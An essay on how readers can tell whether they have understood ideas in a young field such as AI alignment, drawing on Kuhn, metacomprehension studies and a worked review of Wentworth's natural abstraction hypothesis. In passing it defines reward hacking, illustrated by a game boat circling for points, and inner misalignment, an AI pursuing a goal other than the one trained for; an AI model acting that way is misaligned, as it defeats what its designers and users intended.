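# How to Tell Whether You Have Understood an Idea in a Young Research Field

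## What understanding means, and what a young field lacks

A reader who learns an idea from a text can go wrong in two ways. The idea may be false, or the reader may come away with a different idea from the one the author meant. In a settled subject such as mechanics, readers can catch the second mistake by comparing explanations in several textbooks, solving problems with known answers, or asking any of thousands of people. In a young field, they may have only one blog post, the comments under it, and the option of emailing the author. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want even when those systems become very capable, is one such field. Many of its ideas are explained only in their author's own posts and have had only a few careful readers. To check whether they have understood such an idea, a reader first needs to know what "understood" means.

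### Four abilities

The time a pendulum takes to swing over and back depends on its length and on gravity (T = 2π√(L/g)), but not on the weight of the bob. A student might be able to restate this textbook result in their own words. They might also be able to derive it from Newton's second law without looking at the book. They might be able to apply it to a case the book leaves out, such as working out that a pendulum clock on the Moon would take about two and a half times as long per swing as it does on Earth. And they might be able to explain that the formula fails for large swings because its derivation assumes small ones. A pendulum released from the horizontal, for example, takes about 18% longer than the formula gives.

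People use "understand" for all four, but a person or a machine can have one without the others, and the gap is easier to measure in machines. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the time at producing an example, and about as often at editing one. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the results do show that a model can define a concept correctly and still be unable to use it.

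Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a correct definition is much better evidence of understanding in people, because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way. That seems right for haiku, but it is less clear for an idea like the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. One reader takes this as a statement about what is possible, while another takes it as a forecast that advanced AI systems will end up with arbitrary goals. Both can recite the thesis, and their paraphrases may sound fine. But if asked whether the thesis would be refuted if AI companies' training methods reliably produced systems with kind goals, the first reader will answer no and the second yes.

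None of the four abilities requires the idea to be true. A historian can restate, derive and apply a theory that chemists gave up two centuries ago, and say exactly where it fails. Knowing the truth can get in the way. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, remarked in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (second edition, 1970) that students who came to him from the sciences were often his most rewarding group but at first his most frustrating. Because they knew "the right answers", it was hard to get them to analyse an older science in its own terms. Anyone who finds an alignment argument obviously wrong can run into the same problem. They may have found the error, or they may have refuted something nobody proposed, and they can't find out which from an experiment that shows the idea to be false.

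### Knowing that one has understood

Having an ability is different from knowing that you have it, and that knowledge has two parts, calibration and relative accuracy. Calibration is how closely your judgment of your understanding matches your actual understanding. Relative accuracy is how well you can tell which of several ideas you understand better, regardless of how confident you are in general.

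A reader can have good calibration without good relative accuracy, or the reverse. In an invented example, one reader works through ten posts, estimates an 80% chance of having understood each one, and turns out to have understood eight. Their calibration is perfect, but they have no relative accuracy, because ten identical estimates don't distinguish the two posts they misread from the other eight. A second reader feels nearly certain about all ten but slightly less certain about two, and those are the two they misread. This reader is overconfident but knows which posts to reread. Relative accuracy is therefore more useful than calibration for deciding how to spend the next hour.

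### How sciences train their readers

Alignment researchers often describe their field as "preparadigmatic", a word that goes back to Kuhn. He used it for a field whose members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Before Newton, he wrote, no account of light was generally accepted. Some writers thought light was particles coming off bodies, others thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others thought it was an interaction of the medium with something the eye gave out. With no common starting point, each writer on optics had to rebuild the field from its foundations.

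Electricity in the early eighteenth century was in a similar state. There were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. Most of them read each other's work, yet their theories had, in Kuhn's words, "no more than a family resemblance". They may have understood one another and still disagreed, but they had little common ground for telling disagreement from misunderstanding. That changed between about 1740 and 1780, after Benjamin Franklin's theory had explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and won over most of the next generation. Researchers could then stop justifying every concept they used and leave that to textbook writers.

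According to Kuhn, the textbooks mostly give students problems. He uses the term "exemplars" for the solved problems that teach students how a field's concepts apply, such as the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of planets. His main illustration is Newton's second law, f = ma. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²). For a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a gyroscope it is hard to recognise as the same law. A student who can recite f = ma has not yet learned to pick out the force, the mass and the acceleration in a new situation. Students learn that by seeing the new problem as like one they have already solved.

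So a science student can read a chapter, feel that they have understood it perfectly, and then be unable to do the problems at the end. Kuhn treats this experience as familiar to every science student, though he gives no figures for it. The student's feeling of understanding served as a check, and the result was a false pass, which means that someone passes a check despite having misunderstood the idea.

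The statement of a principle can be nearly useless to someone who hasn't learned to apply it to problems. Eighteenth-century physicists usually stated one of their principles as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Daniel Bernoulli used it to work out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank. He imagined each particle of water rising separately afterwards, much as Christiaan Huygens had treated a solid pendulum as a collection of small ones. Kuhn points out that the sentence alone conveys very little to physics students today, even though they know every word of it and can solve the same problems by other means.

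A settled field has commentaries, exercises and experts, and each helps with a different kind of error. A commentary explains the wording, such as what the author meant by a term or which of two readings the rest of the text supports. One sentence of commentary would correct the reader who took the orthogonality thesis for a forecast. But a reader can agree with a commentary without understanding it, just as with the original. An exercise can reveal that lack of understanding, because a student who gets a wrong number can see that it is wrong without help, though this works only for mistakes that the person who set the exercise foresaw. An expert can correct a particular reader's mistake even if nobody foresaw it, and can often say where the idea stops working, which authors tend not to write down. But there are few experts, and the only expert on a new idea may be its author.

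Kuhn saw drawbacks as well as benefits in textbook training, which he called narrow and rigid. He contrasted it with training in philosophy and history, where students read original works and have to judge between rival solutions for themselves. Someone who moves into alignment from physics or computer science has learned from textbooks and now has to learn the way philosophy and history students do.

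### Research debt

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, use the term "research debt" for the explanatory work a field has left undone, which each new reader must then do alone. Their argument rests on a trade-off between the author's effort in explaining an idea and the readers' effort in working it out. The author explains it once, but every reader has to work it out again. In a group of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work, each has one body of ideas to explain and N − 1 to understand, so each person's burden grows with the size of the group. At some point people specialise to limit this work, and the field breaks up.

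They propose distillation as the remedy, in which someone, often not the original author, restates existing research more clearly. They warn that this can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery, and that almost nobody has a job doing it.

A small field might keep its research debt even if everyone agreed that distillation was valuable. Suppose an idea takes ten hours to work out from the original posts, and a distillation that takes 100 hours to write would cut that to four. The distillation would save a net 1,100 hours if 200 people read it, but lose 28 if only twelve did. With these invented numbers, the break-even point is about seventeen readers, and many alignment ideas may never have had seventeen people try seriously to master them.

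Olah and Carter also point out that research debt includes ideas nobody has digested in public, and that some people have a much more developed version of an idea than the one they have shared. A reader may therefore understand the published text exactly and still not have the idea as its author now understands it.

### Where alignment stands

The field is small, and many of its members are new. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety research, much of which is alignment, had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. If those estimates are right, at least half the workforce has joined since 2022. Alignment has courses, textbooks and a journal, but these are recent.

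Researchers also rarely check one another's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim. One person classified all the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. Replication mainly tests whether a result is true, but it also requires someone other than the author to understand the work well enough to repeat it.

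People disagree about whether "preparadigmatic" is the right word for all this. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from the research group Dovetail, gives the usual sense, which is that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for them. People who find the word apt can point to how they read new work. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they need, a trained reader can place a new paper without looking at the author's name, because results come in a few known types. With a new alignment post, the author's name and some keywords are often the best guide available. Some who agree that the field lacks a paradigm still wouldn't want all of it to adopt one, since it might settle too early on the wrong definition of its problem. They would rather researchers state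 in each piece of work what they assume about the AI systems people will build, and about what good behaviour in those systems would be. That would help readers a good deal, because newcomers tend to fill in unstated assumptions wrongly.

Critics of calling alignment "pre-paradigmatic" doubt that Kuhn's scheme applies to the field. Kuhn based it on historical cases, mostly from sciences that aimed at discovery, in which people could disagree even about what counted as an explanation. Alignment researchers aim to build something, a very capable AI system that is good for humanity, and they agree about that goal far more than about how to reach it. These critics think the Apollo programme is a closer comparison than optics before Newton. They also think the label misleads researchers into concluding that they should spend their time explaining their frameworks to one another, when in Kuhn's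 account a paradigm wins by solving problems that supporters of rival paradigms also regard as acute.

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 essay, objects on different grounds. It argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network, took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience. On this view, the subfield has had a paradigm from the start, and that paradigm is now in crisis. The essay concedes that the same work could fairly count as preparadigmatic if it is considered a branch of machine learning instead. One sign of the crisis is that the field has no satisfactory definition of a "feature", the unit in which much of the work describes what networks represent, so a reader who cannot say exactly what a feature is may not have misread anything.

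Kuhn later allowed, in the postscript to his second edition, that the early schools have paradigms too. He said that a mature field has a particular kind of paradigm, one that picks out puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. On this view, the critics can be right about alignment's shared goal and the learner's difficulty remains, because sharing a goal does not give a newcomer a set of problems with known answers.

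### What makes a check informative

Without those answers, a reader has to rely on other checks, and some are much more informative than others. A check is informative if people who understood the idea pass it far more often than people who did not.

Suppose 100 people read a post and 60 understand it, so before any check a given reader has a 60% chance of having understood. Of those 60, 90% pass the check, which makes 54. If the check is easy, and 60% of the 40 who misunderstood also pass, that adds 24. Then 54 of the 78 passes are genuine, and passing raises a reader's confidence of having understood from 60% to about 69%. If only 10% of those who misunderstood pass, that adds 4, so 54 of the 58 passes are genuine and confidence rises to about 93%. The pass rate among readers who understood is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many of those who misunderstood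 pass.

Repeating an easy check helps less than one might hope. Each pass of the easy check multiplies the odds of having understood by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), while each pass of the hard check multiplies them by 9, so it would take six easy passes to outweigh one hard pass. This assumes that the passes are independent, which they usually aren't. For example, someone who mistakes the orthogonality thesis for a forecast will pass a tenth paraphrasing check as easily as the first.

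Mancoridis and colleagues define the ideal check formally. Of all the interpretations of a concept that people actually hold, one is correct, and a "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that only people with that interpretation answer entirely correctly. By definition, then, no human reader who misunderstands the concept can pass. But writing a keystone requires knowing the wrong interpretations. Physics teachers have seen their students' wrong interpretations many times, while the author of a two-year-old alignment idea with a dozen careful readers has not had that experience, so nobody can say what share of people who misread the idea would pass a given check.

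Before relying on any check of understanding, a reader can still ask which particular misreading would make someone fail it. If they cannot think of one, a pass should hardly change their mind about whether that person has understood the idea.

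## How well readers judge their own understanding

Readers most often check their understanding by asking themselves whether they have understood. This is easy, and the answer often determines whether they try any other check, because few people email an author about an idea they think they already understand. Psychologists call this judgment "metacomprehension" and have been measuring its accuracy since the 1980s.

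### Predicting one's own test scores

In most of the experiments, participants read several short texts on different subjects, predict how well they will do on a test of each one, and then take the tests. Andy Matuschak, a designer of learning tools, describes an early example in his notes on Glenberg and Epstein's *Calibration of comprehension* (1985). University students read 15 passages and judged how well they understood them, but their judgments were poorly calibrated.

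Later researchers have mostly measured relative accuracy, usually with the Goodman-Kruskal gamma, which compares the texts two at a time. A pair of texts is concordant if the reader scored higher on the one they expected to do better on, and discordant if they scored lower on it. Ties don't count. With C concordant pairs and D discordant ones,

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

so gamma runs from −1, when every pair is the wrong way round, to +1, when every pair is right. Here is an invented reader with five texts:

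| Text | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Five texts make ten pairs, and six of them are concordant. The four discordant pairs are A with C, and B with each of C, D and E. This reader expected B to be their second-best text, but it was their worst. Their gamma is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2.

Gamma depends only on the order of the predictions. If this reader had predicted three points less for every text, gamma would still be 0.2. If they had predicted a 7 for every text, gamma would be undefined, because every pair would be tied. Gamma is also noisy with so few texts, since reversing one pair would change it from 0.2 to either 0.4 or 0, so researchers average it over many readers.

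Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020, *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*) combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). Some of the studies used a different correlation, but if all had used gamma, the average reader would put about 62 of every 100 untied pairs in the right order, compared with 50 by chance.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the tests. In *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018), Dutch sixth-graders answered five multiple-choice questions on each of six texts. Answers to questions about the same text were only weakly correlated (Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 for a consistent test, was between 0.24 and 0.45). With scores that unreliable, even readers who judged their own understanding perfectly would look mediocre at it.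 But unreliable tests can't be the whole explanation, because in some experiments readers who made their judgments in a different way predicted their scores far better.

### What readers go by

Readers can't observe their own understanding directly, so they infer it from cues. How well a cue works depends on what we count as understanding. The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished three things a reader takes from a text: its wording, the separate statements it makes, and a "situation model" that connects those statements to each other and to what the reader already knew.

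Suppose someone reads a post on reward hacking, which is when an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They may remember the term and the post's example of a boat in a video game that goes round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. But they may still be unable to tell whether a student who memorises past exam papers is doing the same thing. Remembering the term and the example won't help much with that question, which requires a situation model.

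Familiarity with the subject is a poor cue to understanding because readers have it before they open the text. Someone who has worked in machine learning for ten years will feel at home in a post about training whether or not they have followed its argument. Interest in the subject is a poor cue for the same reason. Ease of reading is somewhat better because it depends on the text, but a smoothly written post can be easy to read and hard to apply. Readers also tend to take their effort as a sign that they are learning little. According to the meta-analysis *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), felt effort is only indirectly related to how much people learn.

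When researchers ask readers how they judged their understanding, they usually say they went by how much of the text they could recall. Recall is a sensible cue for predicting a memory score, and many readers seem to think a comprehension test is a memory test. In one experiment, Griffin and colleagues told one group to expect questions about details and another to expect questions that required inferences, and gave both groups sample questions. They told a third group only that there would be tests. Everyone then took both kinds of test. The group that expected inference questions predicted their inference scores more accurately than their memory scores. The other two groups predicted their memory scores more accurately, so readers who aren't told what kind of test to expect seem to judge their memory.

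### Seven ways to judge better

A second meta-analysis from 2020 covered seven methods meant to make readers judge their situation model. It combined 28 comparisons of people who used one of the methods with people who just read, with 2,236 participants in all. The average correlation between predictions and scores was 0.14 for those who just read and 0.41 for those who used a method. If these correlations are treated as gammas, people who just read put about 57 of every 100 pairs in the right order, and people who used a method put about 70 in the right order.

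The two groups' averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart (g = 0.46). The funnel plot showed slight signs that some small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but correcting for this only lowered the estimate to 0.41.

| Method | Comparisons | Effect on relative accuracy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting a comprehension test, with sample questions | 3 | 0.84 | 0.40 to 1.27 |
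| Completing a diagram after a delay | 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 to 1.21 |
| Writing a summary after a delay | 6 | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.77 |
| Drawing a concept map while reading | 2 | 0.47 | −0.08 to 1.03 |
| Listing keywords after a delay | 7 | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.61 |
| Explaining the text to oneself while reading | 2 | 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.89 |
| Reading the text twice | 6 | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.61 |

The order of the methods in this table is much less certain than it looks. The intervals overlap heavily, and a statistical test found no significant differences among the seven methods. Expecting a comprehension test ranks first, but all three of its comparisons come from one paper by Griffin and colleagues. This method takes almost no extra effort. In one of the three experiments, it worked even though participants learned what the tests would be like only after they had finished reading. By then it was too late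 to change how they read, so the method must have changed how they judged their understanding.

The effect of self-explaining was not significant, although the estimate is as large as the one for keywords. It comes from only two experiments. One found a clear benefit, but in the other, people who explained the text to themselves judged their understanding slightly less accurately than people who just read. Perhaps reading and explaining at the same time was too much for them. Judgments did improve in other experiments, where people explained the text to themselves on a second reading. The interval for concept maps also includes zero, so the evidence that they help is weak too.

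#### Why the delay matters

A reader who summarises a text straight after reading it can rely largely on its wording, which is still fresh. Memory for wording and separate statements fades quickly, while the situation model, the reader's mental representation of what the text describes, lasts longer. Someone who writes the summary later has to rely on that model, and finds out how good it is from how well the writing goes.

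Participants in the experiments read all the texts before summarising any, so the delay was usually just the time spent reading the other texts. Engelen and colleagues cite experiments on adults in which delayed keywords raised the average gamma from 0.27 to 0.70, and delayed summaries from 0.28 to 0.60. These gains are much larger than the averages in the table, so they are probably close to the most a reader can hope for.

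Waiting doesn't help readers judge their understanding unless they also write about the text. Thiede and colleagues found in 2005 that readers did not predict any better when they put off their predictions, thought about the text after a delay, or read a list of keywords somebody else had written. In a later experiment, most participants said they had judged their understanding by how much they could recall, whether they had written a summary at once, after a delay or not at all. Recall was a good guide only for those who had written a delayed summary, because by then most of what they could still recall came from their situation model.

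The method doesn't always work. When Engelen and colleagues tried delayed keywords and summaries on 255 sixth-graders, the average gamma was 0.10, and neither task improved it. Children of that age often find it hard to summarize any text well, so difficulty summarizing a particular text may do little to help them judge how well they understood it.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a contrary result in adults. In *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, 70 first-year students in China judged their understanding more accurately without a delay than after one. Students who were asked to guess from a text's title what it would say before they read it judged less accurately. This was one fairly small experiment, and it varied the timing of the judgment, which Thiede and colleagues had already found did not help without a writing task.

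#### Better judgment is not better understanding

Across the same experiments, the seven methods improved test scores by only g = 0.13. Concept maps did considerably better, but delayed summaries and keywords had no detectable effect. Readers can use a delayed summary to find out which text they need to reread, but writing the summary doesn't replace rereading.

Judging your understanding doesn't by itself improve it. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments on whether textbook readers benefit from rating how well they have understood each section. Rating helped only when they first recalled what the section said.

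Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, then tested the method under conditions that should have suited it better. Their 210 participants read five short passages about minerals. Afterwards, some rated how well they understood terms from the passages, some were told to recall the passages silently, and some did both. None of this raised their scores a week later. Hausman and Kubik suggest that people often don't search their memory properly before making such a judgment. If a term feels familiar, they assume they could explain it and stop searching. Silent recall may fail in the same way, since nobody, including the reader, can check how much was recalled.

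### Trying to explain it

Explaining an idea in writing makes it harder to stop studying it too early. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. In the standard procedure, people rate how well they understand something like a zipper or a toilet, write out how it works, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower. People may overrate their understanding at first because they can see some of the device's parts, or because they mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works. The illusion doesn't seem to extend to knowing the names of capital cities or how to bake cookies.

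Trying to explain how one device works can make people less confident that they understand other devices too. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in three experiments on online participants, reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices from 1 to 7, wrote an explanation of one of them, and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the other five, so people who had tried to explain a helicopter, for example, thought they knew less about zippers than they had before.

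To test whether people simply give lower ratings the second time, Meyers and colleagues had some of the 327 participants in the second experiment copy out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of people who wrote explanations. The third experiment, with 264 participants, covered devices as well as snow, earthquakes, trade with China and immigration. As before, explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the others, even unrelated ones.

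So some of the drop in people's confidence has causes other than trying to explain, and much of the rest is a broader loss of confidence that isn't specific to the idea they explained. If a researcher fails to explain one alignment proposal and then feels less sure of three others, they don't yet have evidence that they misunderstood any of the three.

*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a later thesis from the same laboratory, includes a more encouraging analysis, in which ChatGPT graded the quality of people's explanations. The drop in people's ratings of their own understanding was related to how far they had overestimated themselves, but only for the item they had explained. So trying to explain something seems to give people some real information about that one thing, and also to make them feel more ignorant in general. They can locate the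 gap in their understanding by looking through what they wrote for the sentence they couldn't finish.

### Technical terms that seem to explain

A reader can also feel satisfied with an explanation that explains almost nothing. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments in which 6,698 participants rated explanations of scientific findings. Some of the explanations were circular. One explanation of why some candy gives off light when crushed was that crushing it "can result in visible light". Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Participants found such versions more satisfying, even though the additions explain hardly anything more.

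Jargon had this effect only on circular explanations. When an explanation went through every step from cause to effect, adding jargon made it no more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made it less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. Readers don't need to know the term, since invented words such as "dryholysis" also had this effect.

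Many alignment terms could make readers feel they understand something they don't. "Inner misalignment" means, roughly, that a trained system is pursuing a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. Someone who reads that a system "pursued the wrong goal because it was inner misaligned" has learned nothing about why, but may feel that they have. The term is useful for naming the problem, but readers can mistake it for a cause.

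People became less satisfied with circular jargon after they tried to answer a follow-up question about it or write their own explanation. Most couldn't reproduce the jargon. In one group of 374 people, only 22% of the explanations they wrote after reading a version with jargon contained any. Before writing, the people who dropped the jargon predicted poorly how good others would find their explanations. Their predictions were modestly more accurate afterward.

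### Does being good at learning help?

Many researchers are good learners, but that may not make them good judges of what they have learned. In *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 43 sets of results from 2,406 people who had studied a series of items and predicted which ones they would remember. People who remembered more tended to be slightly worse at telling which items they would remember. The correlation between how much people remembered and the relative accuracy of their predictions was −0.10.

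Hu and colleagues trace this to underconfidence. The better learners remembered many items they had expected to forget, and each of these counted against the accuracy of their predictions. Two further experiments, with 102 and 481 adults, gave similar results. In the first, the better learners were still better calibrated, even though they were worse at telling their strong items from their weak ones.

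The items were word pairs, word lists and pictures, so the results don't show that good readers are bad at judging whether they have followed an argument. We also can't infer much about any one person from a correlation as small as −0.10. But it is a reason not to assume that being clever makes a reader's sense of having understood reliable.

### From students to researchers

Nearly all these participants were schoolchildren, students or members of the public, and they were reading short texts they hadn't chosen. The passages about minerals were about 100 words each, and the sixth-graders' texts were about 300. In most of the metacomprehension experiments, participants couldn't reread a text before the test. A researcher, by contrast, may spend a week on a paper, reread it several times and care a great deal about understanding it correctly.

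Some of the findings probably still apply to researchers. Like everyone else, researchers forget wording faster than gist. They also have more of the misleading cues, because they know more of the vocabulary and feel at home with more subjects. The familiarity that makes people stop searching their memory early should be strongest in someone who has seen a term a hundred times but never had to use it. People can also mistake access to knowledge, through a phone or an AI system, for having it themselves.

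A bigger obstacle is the lack of an answer key. Every gamma in this research depends on test scores, which in turn depend on someone who knew what the text meant and wrote the right answers. Physics teachers have gone further and written concept tests whose wrong options are students' usual mistakes. For a new alignment idea, there may be no questions at all. This makes it harder to improve readers' judgment of their own understanding, as well as to measure it. Readers can get themselves to expect a comprehension test, but if they also have to write the sample questions, they will only think of ones that fit their own interpretation.

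Showing a summary to someone else doesn't necessarily solve this. The sixth-graders' 14 teachers had the texts, the test questions and, for many students, the keywords or summaries those students had written. They still couldn't tell which texts a particular student had understood better. Their average gamma was −0.02, though it was based on the same noisy tests as the students' own.

The experiments also don't separate readers who have no situation model from readers who have a good model of the wrong idea, since both get low scores. When writing a delayed summary, the first group would get stuck, while the second would write fluently. The methods in the table help people notice that they are stuck, but there is no obvious reason why these methods should help someone whose misreading is coherent.

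### A self-test for an unexplained paper

Even if nobody has explained a paper, a reader could combine the better-supported methods. Nobody seems to have tested the combination on research papers, so the case for it depends on the evidence for each method.

1. Before reading, write down three or four questions that can't be answered by copying out a sentence. What would the argument say about a case the paper leaves out? Which assumption could go without changing the conclusion? What observation would count against it? It is better if a colleague who has read the paper supplies some of them.
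2. Read the paper, then put it away and read something else. In the experiments, a gap of minutes was often enough. Waiting until the next day is probably safer for a paper that someone has studied closely, because its wording will stay with them for longer.
3. With the paper closed, write out the argument, including why each step follows from the one before. Do this on paper or on a screen, since in one's head it is too easy to stop early. Don't use the paper's special terms. If a step is impossible to write without one of them, mark that step.
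4. Answer the questions, and rate each part of the argument separately. A single rating for the whole paper doesn't say what to reread.
5. Open the paper and compare it with the summary, starting with the marked steps and the parts with the lowest ratings.

Someone who gets stuck at the third step of an explanation has found a particular gap, which is more useful than a general loss of confidence. But they can't always tell whether they missed a step that is in the paper or the author left it out.

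Passing is harder to interpret than failing. The reader from the previous section who thinks the orthogonality thesis is a forecast can still pass. A day later, they write that making an AI system more intelligent won't make it kind, so advanced systems will end up with more or less arbitrary goals. They use no jargon and don't get stuck. Their answer about what would count against the thesis is wrong, but it fits their summary, and they give themselves a high rating.

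The fifth step gives readers their best chance of catching a misreading, because a careful comparison with the text might show that their summary says "will" where Bostrom says "could". But if an author has used an ordinary word in an unusual sense or left an assumption unstated, the misreading may fit the text as well as the intended idea does, and then the self-test won't reveal it.

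## Restating an idea to the person who proposed it

In the restatement check, a reader puts an idea in their own words and asks its author whether they have it right. If a misreading fits the text, the reader won't find it by rereading, but the author might spot it in a minute.

In the simplest version of this check, the reader asks the author "So you're saying that ...?" and the author says yes. A reader who has misunderstood the idea can still pass. For example, someone who mistakes the orthogonality thesis for a forecast could tell Bostrom that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and Bostrom would presumably agree. A more demanding version has five steps.

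1. Write out the idea without the author's special terms, one claim to a sentence. If a sentence runs three claims together, the author may agree with it while doubting one of them.
2. Say which claims the author has proved, which they have tested, and which they are guessing at. Authors of young ideas often move between these within a paragraph.
3. Add an example the author didn't give, and say what the idea implies about it. If a reader wrote that kind AI systems would refute the orthogonality thesis, for example, Bostrom would object at once.
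4. Ask the author for corrections rather than approval. It is harder to be merely polite in answer to "Which of these sentences would you not have written?" than to "Is this right?"
5. Publish the restatement with its corrections, so that the next reader can start from there and other people who know the idea can object.

The third step is probably the most useful, because that is where a reader who has misunderstood the idea is most likely to write something the author can see is wrong.

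### A worked case: natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has spent years developing the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that very different minds, including people and AI systems, will mostly arrive at the same high-level concepts, because the world makes some summaries far more useful than others. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because the effects of that motion are lost in noise long before they reach the mouse. Almost anything else that had to deal with the cat would track the same few facts. If the hypothesis is right, people could hope to find familiar concepts such as "tree" inside an advanced AI system, and perhaps use them to tell it what they want.

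In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of this work. Wentworth's original version was hard to follow because he had spread it over many posts and stated most of the mathematics informally. Readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem.

The three reviewers began by splitting the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that most minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that these abstractions are, mathematically, functions of information that the world stores in many places at once. Wentworth's example is a spinning gear. You can work out how fast it is turning from any small patch, but you can learn almost nothing about an atom on the far side from the exact velocity of a single atom.

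They then divided the two halves into nine smaller claims, some of which could be true while others are false. For example, all minds might draw their concepts from one small stock, but an AI system's concepts could still be foreign to us if people and AI systems draw on different parts of it. Another of the nine claims is that the stock consists of separate items. A mind could in principle ignore a gear's speed ω and its temperature T and track only a combination of the two, such as ω²T, but if this claim is true, minds hardly ever do so.

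#### Writing out the proofs

Wentworth had sketched proofs of two main theorems. In about a year and a half nobody had turned the sketches into full proofs, so the reviewers did. The simpler result is the Telephone theorem, named after the children's game. It concerns a chain of variables

X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …

in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, as each player hears only the previous player. I(X₀; Xₜ), the information that Xₜ carries about X₀, can't increase along the chain. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. From then on almost nothing more gets lost, and what one player can infer about the original message, P(X₀ | Xₜ), is nearly the same as what the next player can infer. The theorem makes this precise by showing that P(X₀ | Xₜ) converges as t grows.

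The theorem doesn't require the surviving information to be small. If every player repeats the message perfectly, even a thousand-page message arrives whole, and the theorem still holds. But Wentworth had sometimes cited it to show that distant parts of a system interact only through a low-dimensional summary, meaning one with relatively few numbers. The reviewers objected that the theorem doesn't address how many numbers the summary needs.

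#### Asking Wentworth

The reviewers met Wentworth to confirm their understanding and sent him a draft before publishing. In a 2022 post, he had mentioned a proof that would connect his second theorem to redundant information. He told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false. Someone who had read only his posts would still have believed a result that he no longer believed.

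### What the comments still turned up

After publication, Wentworth answered the criticisms one by one. He agreed that his claim about low-dimensional summaries had been too strong, and said he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that the constraints in his theorem would be low-dimensional in practice, but he now thought this might not be true in general.

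Wentworth also defended his informal proofs, saying he added formality only once he knew it was the right formality. The theorems dealt with infinite limits, and he already thought the final theory would have to deal with finite systems, but he didn't yet know how. So he sketched the proofs at about the level of detail he expected to survive the change. He thought academic incentives push people to prove something completely in a setting that doesn't match reality, because such work is easier to defend. In an earlier podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he made a similar argument about modularity, the tendency of organisms and neural networks to divide into parts. He said that one can still prove theorems with the wrong definition of modularity, but they will require too many assumptions to get too little in return.

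One of the reviewers replied that they hadn't realised from the posts that Wentworth saw his results this way. Most of his writing had suggested to them that a large part of the theory was finished. They had misjudged how much he thought he had established, even after reading the posts closely, writing out the proofs, meeting him and showing him a draft. The reviewer still thought that more precision would get Wentworth to true results faster.

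Another exchange in the comments also tested understanding by restatement. The reviewers had objected that the amount of redundant information depends on how one describes a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a wall, the position of each gives some information about the position of the other. But the same pair can also be described by its centre of mass and the displacement between the particles, and these may give no information about each other. Wentworth answered that physical effects are local, which strongly favours one way of dividing the world into parts. The reviewer restated this as the claim that any "reasonable" change of description breaks down into small local changes, but doubted it because physicists use centres of mass all the time. Wentworth seemed to mean something narrower by "reasonable" than any description a physicist might want. They still disagreed,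 but the restatement had shown them that they needed to settle what "reasonable" meant.

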